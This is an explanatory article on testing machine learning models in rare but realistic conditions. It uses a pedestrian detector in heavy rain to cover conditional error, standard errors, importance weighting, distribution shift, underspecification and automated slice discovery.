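# Testing how AI models perform in rare but realistic conditions

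## Why an average score says little about rare conditions

A machine learning model learns a task from examples, and anyone who wants to use it has to find out how well it performs on new cases. The standard method is to use a test set, a collection of cases that developers keep out of training and for which people have recorded the right answers. For example, a pedestrian detector finds people in images from a car's camera. Its test set is a collection of street scenes in which annotators have drawn a box around every pedestrian, and evaluators report the proportion of pedestrians that the detector missed.

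An average score mostly reflects how a model performs in the situations that make up most of the test set. It is weak evidence of how a self-driving car will handle a cloudburst, thick fog or a flooded road. Cars do meet these conditions, but a sample of ordinary driving contains few of them. Flooded roads led the robotaxi company Waymo to recall 3,791 vehicles, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026).

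### The base distribution and the average

Any use of a model brings with it a mix of situations, some common and some rare. The base distribution is that mix, with its true frequencies, for the use under evaluation. A rare condition is a describable state of the world, such as heavy rain, that has a small but positive probability under the base distribution, and that probability is the condition's share. Evaluators cannot examine every situation, so they draw a random sample, in which each situation has a chance of selection that matches its frequency. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the same idea for language models: the questions in a test are a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions, and the quantity of interest is the model's mean score over that population. (If the model's training data came from a different mix, the difference is a distribution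 shift, which is a separate problem.)

The average error over the base distribution is a weighted sum. Divide all situations into conditions that do not overlap, and then

average error = (share of condition 1 × error in condition 1) + (share of condition 2 × error in condition 2) + …

The error in one condition is an instance of conditional performance, the model's performance among the cases in which that condition holds.

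Take a pedestrian detector that misses 2% of pedestrians in ordinary conditions and 20% in heavy rain, where heavy rain makes up 0.5% of camera frames. To keep the counting simple, suppose that each frame shows exactly one pedestrian. The overall miss rate is 0.995 × 2% + 0.005 × 20% = 2.09%. Now suppose that engineers halve the misses in heavy rain and change nothing else. In a random sample of 100,000 frames, the expected counts are these:

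| Condition | Frames | Misses before | Misses after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99,500 | 1,990 | 1,990 |
| Heavy rain | 500 | 100 | 50 |
| All | 100,000 | 2,090 (2.09%) | 2,040 (2.04%) |

A large gain in safety during heavy rain moves the overall score by only 0.05 percentage points. Many different detectors also share the first detector's score of 2.09%, so the average alone can't distinguish them. One of them misses 1.6% of pedestrians in ordinary conditions and every pedestrian in heavy rain.

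A real dataset, the Waymo Open Dataset, comes close to these proportions, with rain in 0.5% of its validation frames. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *SPG*, tested a detector that finds vehicles in lidar data, the point clouds that a laser scanner records. On the Waymo validation frames, it scored 56.5 out of 100 in average precision, which reflects both missed objects and false alarms. On a set from Kirkland, Washington, in which every frame was rainy, it scored 34.7. It scored 56.0 on dry frames from Kirkland, so the rain, rather than the town, seems to account for most of the fall. If average precision behaved like a plain average, which it does only roughly, rainy frames as bad as Kirkland's would lower the Waymo score by about 0.1 points. The detector's training data was also almost entirely dry, so the 22-point fall reflects both the difficulty of rain and the model's lack of training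 in it.

### Standard error

Is a fall from 2.09% to 2.04% large enough to notice? That depends on how much the score would vary by luck. Imagine that the evaluators discard their 100,000 frames and draw 100,000 new ones from the same base distribution. The detector is the same, but the new sample happens to contain slightly more or fewer hard cases, and the score changes a little. The standard error is the typical size of such changes, or more exactly the standard deviation of the score across repeated samples. For a test with only right and wrong answers, Miller gives the formula

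standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the observed rate and n the number of independent cases. With p = 0.0209 and n = 100,000 it comes to 0.045 percentage points, or about 45 misses. The improvement in heavy rain removed 50. A 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, runs from 2.00% to 2.18% and easily takes in the improved detector's 2.04%.

The uncertainty is greater if each version of the detector is tested on its own random sample, because both scores then vary. The standard error of the difference is about 0.064 points, more than the difference itself. Testing both versions on the same frames can greatly reduce this error. Miller recommends computing the difference case by case, so that the effects of frames that are easy or hard for both versions cancel out, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends paired comparison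 as a general practice. If the new version corrects 50 misses in heavy rain and behaves identically everywhere else, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.007 points, which is small enough to make the gain clear.

But retrained models seldom behave identically everywhere else. If the two versions also disagree on 1,000 ordinary frames, and each is right on half of them, the standard error of the difference is about 0.032 points. The gain is then roughly one and a half standard errors, below the conventional threshold of 1.96. Even when the paired test does detect a difference, the overall score doesn't show that the difference is in the rain frames.

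### How few rare cases a random sample holds

Scoring the heavy-rain frames separately gives an estimate for that condition, but an imprecise one, because a random sample of 100,000 frames contains only about 500 of them. Evaluators call a subset defined by a stated condition a slice. For this slice, with p = 0.20 and n = 500, the same formula gives a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, forty times that of the overall score. The 95% interval runs from about 16.5% to 23.5%.

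That is precise enough to separate a miss rate of 20% from one of 10%, which the overall score could not do, but not 20% from 18%. Smaller slices are less precise. If a tenth of the heavy-rain frames were taken at night, the slice for heavy rain at night has only 50 frames and a standard error of 5.7 points. The standard error falls only with the square root of the number of cases, so reducing it to half a point in heavy rain takes 6,400 heavy-rain frames. A random sample would need 1.28 million frames to contain that many.

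These figures assume that the 500 frames are independent, which is optimistic. A camera that records a rainstorm produces many near-identical frames of the same street, in the same light and perhaps with the same pedestrian. Miller describes a correction for cases that arrive in related groups. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 points to 1.34. If frames from one storm resembled each other as strongly, the standard error of 1.8 points would rise to about 5.5, and the interval would stretch from roughly 9% to 31%, too wide to distinguish 20% from 10%.

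Published tests on real images also have few examples of rare conditions. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran eight pedestrian detectors on four street datasets and counted a pedestrian as missed unless the detector's box overlapped the annotators' box by more than half. They could label 3,800 images as non-rainy and 277 as rainy; fog and snow were too rare to analyse. Averaged over the eight detectors, the miss rate for adults was 17.9% without rain and 29.1% in rain of any strength, but individual detectors differed widely from this average. The miss rate of Faster R-CNN, a general object detector, rose from 4.4% to 4.9%, while that of MGAN, a specialised pedestrian detector, rose from 26.5% to 53.0%. For children, every detector's miss rate in rain is a multiple of 5%, as would be expected from a sample of just 20 children. With 20 cases and a miss rate near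 one half, the standard error is about 11 percentage points.

Li and colleagues suspect that droplets on the camera cause much of the loss. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) reports a very small trial that fits that explanation. A camera system detected a pedestrian in every dry interval but in only 8.3% of intervals in real rain, and in 41.6% when a device blew air to clear the lens. The trial is too small to establish a miss rate for rain in general. But because effects range from none to near-total failure, evaluators have to measure conditional performance for each system rather than assume a typical value.

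Some conditions are much rarer than heavy rain at 0.5%. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) note in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* that clear daytime scenes dominate the large driving datasets. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), Xu, Lin and colleagues at Waymo searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for unusual and difficult scenarios, such as animals or furniture on the road. Their automatic search kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers then cut this to 0.03% of the original miles. A condition that rare would appear in about 30 of 100,000 random frames. *Dash2Sim* (2026) points out that within a fixed operational design domain (the conditions in which a developer states that its automated system is designed to work), each additional hour of driving brings mostly common scenes, so rare events become more and more expensive to collect.

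### Whether the average is the right target

A large enough budget would fix the lack of precision described so far, but Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) object to the average itself in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*. They argue that a random test set gives every case the same weight, so the score responds most to failures in common situations and least to failures in rare ones. It also gives every failure the same weight. Mistaking a person for an animal counts as much as mistaking a cat for a dog, and a missed stop sign counts the same whether or not a cyclist is crossing. A system with 99% accuracy may therefore have severe faults within the remaining 1%. In their view, this way of testing discourages developers from looking for such faults. Software engineers, by contrast, have long written tests for specific stress conditions and ranked failures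 by severity.

The paper makes an argument and reports no experiment, but the same group, joined by Katherine Heller, later published some evidence of how researchers test models. For *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) read 200 papers from leading conferences on language processing, computer vision and medical imaging, of which 195 evaluated a model. The test data came from the same distribution as the training data in 175 of them. Only 26 gave error bars, and few broke results down by subgroup. Many of these papers aimed to compare learning methods, and an average may be enough for that, so the survey does not show how a car company tests a product before release.

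A good reply to the objection is that users of the detector ultimately care about expected harm, which is also a weighted sum: for each condition, share × error × harm per error. If every miss does about the same harm, expected harm is proportional to the average error, and rare conditions deserve their small weight. In the running example, heavy rain accounts for 100 of 2,090 misses, under 5%. Engineers who lower the ordinary miss rate from 2% to 1.9% prevent about as many misses as engineers who eliminate every miss in heavy rain, and may well find it easier. Anyone who still gives rain priority would have to explain why hitting a pedestrian is worse in the rain than in the sun.

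The reply assumes that all failures are equivalent and that performance on the test data matches performance in actual use. Hutchinson and colleagues identify both among the assumptions behind using accuracy as a measure of usefulness. Neither is safe for driving. Wet roads lengthen braking distances, so a late or missed detection leaves less chance of recovery. If a miss in heavy rain did ten times the harm of an ordinary miss, rain would account for a third of the total harm instead of a twentieth. The share of frames with heavy rain also varies between cities. In a city where it is 2%, the same detector's overall miss rate rises to 2.36%. If heavy rain is much the same from place to place, an evaluator can recompute the average for any city or any weighting of harms from the conditional miss rates, but not from the original average alone.

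Rostamzadeh and colleagues recommend that developers write test cases for rare conditions, and they count adversarial examples, which are inputs constructed to make a model fail, among the useful kinds. A realistic case, however, must have a positive probability of occurring in the intended use. Heavy rain meets that requirement even if it is rare. DeepBillboard, a system that Li and colleagues mention, generates billboards whose patterns cause an automated car to steer wrongly, and it searches for those patterns without considering how likely a car is to encounter them. Such a test can expose a weakness that an attacker might exploit. But the share of driving that would involve these billboards is unknown, so the failure rate on them cannot be included in the weighted sum.

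## How a rare-condition test differs from a distribution-shift test

Because random samples contain so little heavy rain, evaluators usually collect rainy frames on purpose. They might build a test set in which half the frames show heavy rain, although it makes up only 0.5% of ordinary driving. Whether this mismatch makes the test one of distribution shift depends on what the evaluators want to estimate.

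### Three distributions

A test involves two distributions besides the base distribution. The training distribution is the mix of situations in the data the model learned from. Evaluators draw their test cases from the other, which is called a proposal distribution if they choose it to make rare cases come up more often. In the standard method, all three are the same, because developers hold out a random part of their data for testing and assume that future use will resemble it.

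In a rare-condition test, evaluators change only the distribution of the test cases. For example, a car's object detector will be used on the same roads and in the same weather as before, but the evaluators look more closely at how it performs in one part of that weather. In a distribution-shift test, evaluators measure how the model performs under a base distribution that differs from the training distribution or from a reference distribution used in an earlier test.

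| Test | Condition | Share in training data | Share in base distribution | Share among test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Heavy rain | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Rare-condition test | Heavy rain | 0.5% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Move to a rainier city | Heavy rain | 0.5% | 5% | 50% |
| Condition new to the model | Dust storm | 0% | 1% | Any share above 0% |

The two kinds of test can overlap. The lidar detector's score in Kirkland's rain measures both how well it performs in rain and how well it performs on data unlike its training data.

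### One set of rain frames for two questions

Suppose the test set has 5,000 frames of heavy rain and 5,000 ordinary frames, each with one pedestrian. The detector misses 20% of the pedestrians in heavy rain (1,000) and 2% of the others (100). The raw miss rate is 11%, which would apply only in a place where it rained heavily half the time.

To recover the miss rate for the intended use, evaluators multiply each case by its importance weight, which is its probability under the base distribution divided by its probability under the proposal distribution. A rainy frame has a weight of 0.005 / 0.5 = 0.01, and an ordinary frame has a weight of 0.995 / 0.5 = 1.99. The weighted number of misses is 1,000 × 0.01 + 100 × 1.99 = 209 out of 10,000, which matches the earlier rate of 2.09%.

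Now the company considers a second city, where heavy rain has a share of 5%. The weights become 0.1 and 1.9, the weighted number of misses is 100 + 190 = 290, and the miss rate is 2.9%. The detector's average is worse because rain is more common, though its performance in rain hasn't changed. The evaluators have answered a question about distribution shift without recording any new frames.

*Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) turns this calculation into a general method. The user writes short rules that sort cases into slices, such as whether a product review contains the word "not". The method compares how often the slices occur in a labelled dataset and in an unlabelled sample from the new setting, then reweights the labelled cases to match the sample. When the rules captured the whole difference between the two settings, the estimates were up to three times as accurate as those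 from standard importance weighting. Both this method and the driving example require the relation between the input and the right answer to be the same in both places. If heavy rain in the second city is heavier, or falls mostly at night, estimates based on the old rain frames will be wrong.

Reweighting also fails when the labelled data contains no examples of a condition, because there is nothing to weight. Suppose that 1% of frames in the second city show dust storms, a condition absent from both the training data and the test set. If heavy rain still makes up 5% of frames and ordinary frames the remaining 94%, those two conditions contribute 2.88 points to the miss rate. The dust storms could add anything from zero to one point, and evaluators can't narrow that range until they find frames of dust storms. They can then estimate the miss rate as they would for any other condition, but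 the detector still will not have been trained on dust storms. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls this case attribute generalization and treats it separately from a change in shares.

When a model does worse in a new place, its developers may not know which of these changes is responsible. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) divides the rise in error into three parts, which it attributes to an increase in hard cases of a familiar kind, a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, and cases that were rare or absent in training. In one example, a model that predicts whether people are employed was right for 70% of people in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland.

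The method compares the two places through a shared distribution, which gives most weight to situations that are common in both. When the presence of heavy rain is the only feature, the shared distribution for the two cities contains 0.93% heavy rain, and the detector's miss rate on it is 2.17%. The method then attributes 0.08 points of the total 0.81-point rise to more of the familiar hard cases, 0.73 to cases that were rare in training, and none to a changed relation between rain and misses. Cai and colleagues warn that the split between familiar and rare cases can be somewhat arbitrary. The zero for a changed relation is more useful, because it means heavy rain is no harder for the detector in the second city than in the first. It would no longer be zero if the miss rate in heavy rain were 25% in the second city.

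*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a related method that searches for the subgroups in which performance fell most. A domain expert must set a minimum subgroup size beforehand. With a minimum of 1%, the search would miss any problem that occurs only in heavy rain in the first city.

### Is a slice a shifted distribution?

Much of the research literature uses terms that don't seem to distinguish the two kinds of test. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with realistic distribution shifts and described each as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals or regions. They call the problem domain generalization when the test domains do not occur in the training data, and subpopulation shift when the same domains occur in both but in different proportions. Under subpopulation shift, researchers usually judge a model by its worst domain. For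 example, a model that identifies land use from satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

By this definition, a test set of only rainy frames is a subpopulation shift, since the proportion of frames with heavy rain rises from 0.5% to 100%. One could therefore argue that a rare-condition test is just an extreme distribution-shift test.

The objection is right that the same images can serve in both tests, and the detector misses 20% of the pedestrians in them either way. But the evaluators are estimating different quantities. If 20% is the miss rate conditional on heavy rain, it has a weight of 0.5% in the weighted sum and contributes 0.1 percentage points to the overall miss rate. If 20% is the average under a shifted base distribution, it is the overall miss rate for a place where it always rains heavily. Using that figure as a forecast for the second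 city would overstate the city's 2.9% miss rate about sevenfold.

Researchers who study subpopulation shift still have a good reason to report results for the worst group. If the groups' shares could take any values, the worst possible mix would consist entirely of the group with the highest error. Minimising the worst case over all possible shares is therefore the same problem as minimising the error in the worst group, as Yang and colleagues explain. A developer who has no idea where customers will drive might reasonably plan for the 20%. A company that operates in one city and knows its weather would find that figure far too pessimistic as an average, but would still need it as a measure of performance in rain. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) separates the two research problems partly by their targets, which are the worst domain for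 subpopulation shift and the average for domain generalization.

Comparing training and test data does not always give a clear classification. Koh and colleagues note that a test domain might appear in the training set at a very low frequency, which makes the problem a hybrid. Heavy rain that makes up 0.5% of the training set is an example. Some shifts also cause no appreciable drop in performance, and Koh and colleagues list a change of location in BDD100K, a set of driving images, as one of them.

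Evaluators could avoid labelling rain frames if they could predict the miss rate from unlabelled ones. Several algorithms attempt this kind of prediction for shifted data in general, but *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that they fail on subpopulation shifts that involve a strong spurious correlation, meaning an association in the training data that does not hold elsewhere. They did not fail when the subpopulations were simply categories of object, without such a correlation. A driving dataset could easily contain a spurious correlation. If most of its rainy frames came from motorways, a detector might learn to associate rain with empty pavements, and its miss rate would be hard to predict from unlabelled frames.

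### Stress tests and models with equal scores

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "stress test" for an evaluation that uses specially designed inputs to check behaviour that cannot be inferred from the score on ordinary held-out data. It describes three kinds of stress test.

In a stratified evaluation, the evaluators sort an existing test set by some feature and compare the scores. As a rare-condition test of the pedestrian detector, they could group the frames by rain intensity and report a miss rate for each group.

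In a distribution-shift test, evaluators define a new distribution and measure the model's average performance on it. For example, a company might take all its frames from a rainier city, or from a camera model it has not used before. The result measures performance on a different base distribution, unless the new distribution is a slice of the old one.

In a contrastive evaluation, testers compare matched versions of a single case. They could show a pedestrian detector the same street scene dry and wet, and check whether it still finds every pedestrian. Causal image editing is one way to produce the pair. If the detector finds a pedestrian in the dry version but misses the same person in the wet one, that is good evidence that the change in the image caused the miss. But the proportion of such failures reflects the miss rate in real rain only if the chosen scenes resemble those in which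 rain falls. Far fewer people may be on foot in a downpour, and those who are may carry umbrellas.

D'Amour and colleagues used these tests to study underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. The copies scored almost the same on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a mean accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the mean was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. The spread depended on the alteration, and was only 0.3 points when the researchers changed the brightness. A copy's accuracy on the original photographs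 was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the altered ones.

We might expect the same in rare conditions. Misses in heavy rain barely affect the overall miss rate, so a developer who selects models by that rate is hardly selecting for a low miss rate in heavy rain.

The direct evidence for slices, however, is weaker than the evidence for shifted data. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that classifies skin conditions and compared their accuracy by skin type within an ordinary test set. Accuracy varied more between versions within some skin types than it did overall. But of the four types they tested, only one varied by more than small samples could readily explain, with a p-value of 0.03. They call this result exploratory, and with four comparisons, at least one p-value that low would turn up by chance about one time in nine. Their test on eye scans, which used images from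 a type of camera absent from training, gave clearer evidence, with a p-value of 0.007.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, to test whether some random seeds produce better models than others. He split the test set in half. The quarter of the models that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so their apparent advantage was almost all sampling noise. But when the test data came from a different distribution than the training data, the differences between runs were real and large.

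Jordan's result for ordinary data does not rule out real differences between runs in a rare condition. His estimate implies that true accuracy on the ordinary distribution varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.03 points. If accuracy in a condition that makes up 0.5% of the data varied by 5 points between runs, that would add only 0.025 points to the variation in average accuracy.

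Other studies show that the size of the effect differs widely between tasks:

- *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) reports five runs each of several configurations that learned to judge whether two shapes are the same. In the two configurations that generalised best, most runs did well on new kinds of image, but one or two did much worse on all of them. Only the order of the training examples had varied.
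- In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), the seed made very little difference to models that learned from tables, on either ordinary or shifted data.
- For a language model fine-tuned in a low-resource language, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling variation, even on a fixed benchmark.
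- *Sherpa* (2026), which trains language models to teach, reports standard deviations of 1.6 points on familiar kinds of task and 2.6 on unfamiliar ones. With only three runs, that gap could easily be chance.

Accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data can move in opposite directions. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) produced a negative correlation between the two by training models until they fitted a dataset with many wrong labels. The correlation was positive when few labels were wrong or training was stopped early.

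A miss rate measured in heavy rain applies only to the trained model that was tested. If engineers retrain the detector with the same data and settings, they should measure the rate again. If they want to claim that a new training method is better in rain, they should compare several runs of each method, because a larger test set can't replace the extra runs. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) calculated that, with a modest assumed level of underspecification in medical imaging, claims based on differences of about 1% are highly likely to be false however many test cases are used. Evaluators may need far less than a full set of stress tests to choose between two particular models that fit the data equally well. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalises the smallest test that can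 decide between them.

### Searching for the small shift that hurts most

In the tests described so far, the evaluators knew which shift to consider. In *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) search for a harmful shift, using only data from the original distribution. Their introductory example is a model that predicts disease from a patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and the test result. Doctors order tests more often for sick patients, so the order itself is evidence of disease, and the model may fail if testing policy changes.

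The user first names the probabilities that might change, such as the probability that a doctor orders a test for a healthy patient. The method represents each change as a number δ added to the log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), and limits the total size of the changes to keep them plausible. The distributions that these changes can produce form the parametric robustness set. The method then searches this set for the distribution under which the model's expected loss is highest.

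Every distribution in the set is a reweighting of the original data, so importance weights could in principle give the loss for each. But large weights make the estimates erratic, and a search tends to settle on distributions whose estimated loss is high by accident. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the loss near the original distribution by a quadratic function,

loss(δ) ≈ loss(0) + δ × slope + ½ × δ² × curvature,

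and estimate the slope and curvature from the original data. With several changing probabilities, δ becomes a list of numbers, and efficient algorithms exist for finding the worst combination.

For heavy rain alone, the slope is 0.005 × 0.995 × (20% − 2%), or about 0.09 points. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises heavy rain's share from 0.5% to 1.35% and the miss rate to 2.24%, compared with 2.22% under the approximation. Reaching the rainier city's share of 5% requires a δ of 2.35, at which the approximation gives 2.54% and the true miss rate is 2.9%. The method can therefore substantially understate the effect when a rare condition becomes ten times as common, although evaluators can compute that case directly with weights.

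In the main experiment, the researchers generated artificial faces with known attributes and tested a classifier that predicts gender. They allowed 31 probabilities to change by a limited amount. The search found shifts that lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. One of these shifts, which among other changes raised the proportion of older women who were bald from 4.7% to 10.9%, lowered accuracy more than any of 400 random shifts of the same size. The quadratic method found a more harmful shift than a search with importance weights in 96% of trials, and took 0.01 seconds instead of 2.14.

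An earlier method, from *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020), finds the subsample of a chosen size on which the model performs worst. Thams and colleagues object that it is hard to choose a plausible size. In their laboratory example, the worst 20% subsample is one in which every healthy patient gets a test and no sick patient does. Limits on how much a named probability can change are easier to judge. For example, a meteorologist could say whether heavy rain might become twice as common.

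Still, the search covers only recorded attributes, and only changes in how often they occur. It can't detect a change in what rain looks like. Every distribution in the set reweights the original data, so if that data contains no dust storms, none of the distributions will either. Thams and colleagues warn that the worst case will be too optimistic if the user leaves out an important change.

### Out of context and out of distribution

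Madras and Zemel (2021), in *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, make a distinction similar to the one between rare and shifted conditions. An out-of-context case has a low but non-zero density in the training distribution. An out-of-distribution case usually comes from a different domain. For a model trained on photographs, a cow indoors would be out of context, and a cartoon of a cow would be out of distribution.

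They also describe a recipe that covers many existing tests. The evaluators choose some recorded information about each case, such as the background of a photograph, decide which values count as out of context, and restrict the test set to cases with those values. They may also remove such cases from the training set, which changes what the test measures. For example, a test on rainy frames measures performance in a rare condition if engineers leave rainy frames in the training data, but in an entirely new condition if they remove them. In the second case, a poor result is little evidence of how a detector trained on some rain would perform.

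Madras and Zemel tested the recipe on COCO, a set of everyday photographs with labelled objects and surroundings. They looked for hard positives, where an object is present in an unusual context, and hard negatives, where it is absent from a context in which it usually appears. One criterion used objects that often occur together, such as cars and roads. By that criterion, a photograph of the inside of an aeroplane is a hard positive for "aeroplane", because no sky is visible. A second criterion compared the photographs' captions and selected different cases. With either criterion, the models had a higher average loss on the hard cases in nearly all of 171 recognition tasks. But the measurements differed between the two sets of cases, so evaluators who report performance "out of context" have to say what they mean by context.

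Madras and Zemel define "unusual" relative to the training data, whereas a rare condition is one that seldom occurs in actual use. Conditions that are rare in use are often unusual in the training data too, unless developers deliberately collect more examples of them. If half of the training frames show heavy rain, rain is no longer out of context for the detector, but it is still a rare condition because its share on the road is still 0.5%.

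### Borderline cases

Some conditions become more or less common as the climate changes. If heavy rain's share of driving rises from 0.5% to 1%, the detector's overall miss rate rises from 2.09% to 2.18%. This is a distribution shift relative to last year's measurement, but an evaluator who defines the base distribution as next year's driving would use the forecast share from the start. Stating the base distribution's date and place helps readers know which shares the evaluator used and when to update them.

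A change in severity is harder to handle because it can happen within a category. Suppose four-fifths of heavy rain is moderate, with a miss rate of 15%, and one-fifth is extreme, with a miss rate of 40%. The average miss rate for heavy rain is 20%. If the extreme part grows to two-fifths, the average rises to 25%, although the detector is the same and every frame is still labeled "heavy rain". If evaluators use narrower slices, each with enough frames, they can treat the change as another shift in shares and reweight their existing results.

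Other conditions are possible but have never been recorded. A storm of unprecedented strength has a positive probability, so it is a rare condition, but nobody has observed what share of cases it makes up. Evaluators can still estimate how the detector would perform in one, perhaps by simulating it, but they can't give the result an exact weight in the overall miss rate.

Testers can sometimes set an upper limit on how often a rare condition occurs. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, its probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If a city has ten years of daily records with no storm of the kind being tested, the limit is 3/3,650, or about 0.08% of days. If the detector missed every pedestrian on those days, the storm would add at most 0.08 percentage points to the overall miss rate, nearly as much as the 0.1 points from ordinary heavy rain. This limit assumes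 that the days are independent and that the climate of the past ten years will continue, but record-breaking weather gives reason to doubt both assumptions.

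## Choosing rare conditions and collecting real examples of them

Evaluators have to decide which rare conditions to look for before they can oversample them. Heavy rain is an obvious choice, but spray from a lorry or low sun on a wet road is easier to forget. If nobody lists a condition, evaluators won't collect test frames for it or measure its miss rate. They therefore use several sources to build the list. They will still overlook some conditions, so they also need a separate estimate of the chance of meeting an unlisted one.

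### Sources for the list

The operational design domain limits which conditions evaluators need to test thoroughly. If a company states that its robotaxis will drive at night and in rain but not in snow, evaluators need to test several levels of darkness and rain but can give snow less attention. They still need to include some snow, because it may start falling during a trip.

Hazard analysis starts from the harm and works back to the conditions that could cause it. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) explains that the international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers risks in automated driving that don't result from hardware or software faults. For example, a camera that works as designed may still not show a pedestrian through spray. The standard calls the circumstances that can set off such a failure "triggering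 conditions" and describes a systematic analysis of them. In system-theoretic process analysis, one of the techniques in its annex, the analyst takes a harmful action, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian, and traces it back through the brakes, software and sensors to the circumstances that could produce it.

A condition on this list is only suspected of affecting performance until someone tests it. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) describes a matrix of test cases in which engineers vary each suspected condition and compare the results with performance under normal conditions. The comparison shows whether the condition affects performance and at what level the effect begins. The same paper says the real world contains infinitely many triggering conditions, too many for people to list by hand.

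Adee and Gansch (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, note that the standard's list of factors is not exhaustive and that the standard gives no concrete method for finding new ones. They propose a loop in which engineers use a probability model of the known conditions and a significance test to pick scenes for experts to examine. The experts name conditions that might explain the poor performance, and the engineers add those conditions to the model and test it again.

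Weather records show how often each condition occurs, as well as which conditions occur. If a city's gauges recorded heavy rain in 44 of a year's 8,760 hours, it rained heavily 0.5% of the time. The share of driving done in heavy rain may be lower, if people stay at home, or higher, if more of them call a taxi. Evaluators should therefore weight each hour by the distance the cars drove in it.

Incident reports, such as those of the flooded roads that led to Waymo's recall, identify conditions that have already caused trouble and are good candidates for the list. But they leave out the times a car met the same condition safely, so they are a poor basis for estimating the condition's miss rate.

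### Algorithms that search for weak slices

Algorithms can also propose conditions. They search a labelled dataset for slices on which the model makes many errors, a task that researchers call slice discovery. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, want such a slice to be coherent as well, meaning that a person can recognise what its cases have in common. Their method has three steps:

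1. A model trained on pairs of images and text converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places images with similar content close together.
2. A clustering method groups the images by their embeddings, their correct labels and the tested model's predictions, so that similar images with similar errors end up together.
3. The program describes each group in words, which it can do because text has embeddings in the same space.

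Eyuboglu and colleagues tested this in 1,235 settings they built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each setting had at least one known coherent slice on which the model did badly. Domino found 36% of these slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In the settings designed to have rare slices, the slice made up between 1% and 10% of its class, so even the rarest was about twice as common as heavy rain in the running example.

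Newer methods do better on newer tests. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose reasons why an object detector might fail, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A second model scores how well each object in the dataset fits each description, and the method keeps the descriptions for which errors rise with the score. For the test, experts defined a set of weak slices beforehand, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to them. GH-ESD returned 102 slices, of which 74% were related to a known weak slice, and together they covered 90% of the known ones. HiBug2, an earlier method that combines simple tags, returned 3,666 slices, of which 36% were related to a known one.

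These figures probably overstate how well both methods work. A language model judged whether two slices were related. The researchers had also replaced the detectors' output with the correct answer for every object outside the known slices, so unrelated errors couldn't interfere. Another common score, precision-at-10, is lenient too. *CB-SLICE* (2026) matches each known slice with the discovered slice that fits it best, then computes what proportion of the discovered slice's top ten cases belong to the known one, so a program can also return hundreds of meaningless slices without lowering its score.

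Someone has to look at the slices and say where the model fails. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed 15 people 40 slices of photographs and collected 180 hypotheses about where an object detector failed. They checked each hypothesis on further photographs that matched it. People who saw slices from Domino or a similar program, PlaneSpot, were right more often than people who saw a random selection of errors, but they were still sometimes wrong. Different people also often drew different conclusions from the same slice.

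The number of photographs in a slice that fitted a hypothesis had no significant association with whether the hypothesis was correct. For instance, a slice might consist almost entirely of stop signs in snow, even though the detector finds most other snowy stop signs. It may have missed the ones in the slice because they were also far away. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) concludes from this study that evaluators should treat a discovered slice as a hypothesis, then collect all the relevant cases they can find, including those the model got right.

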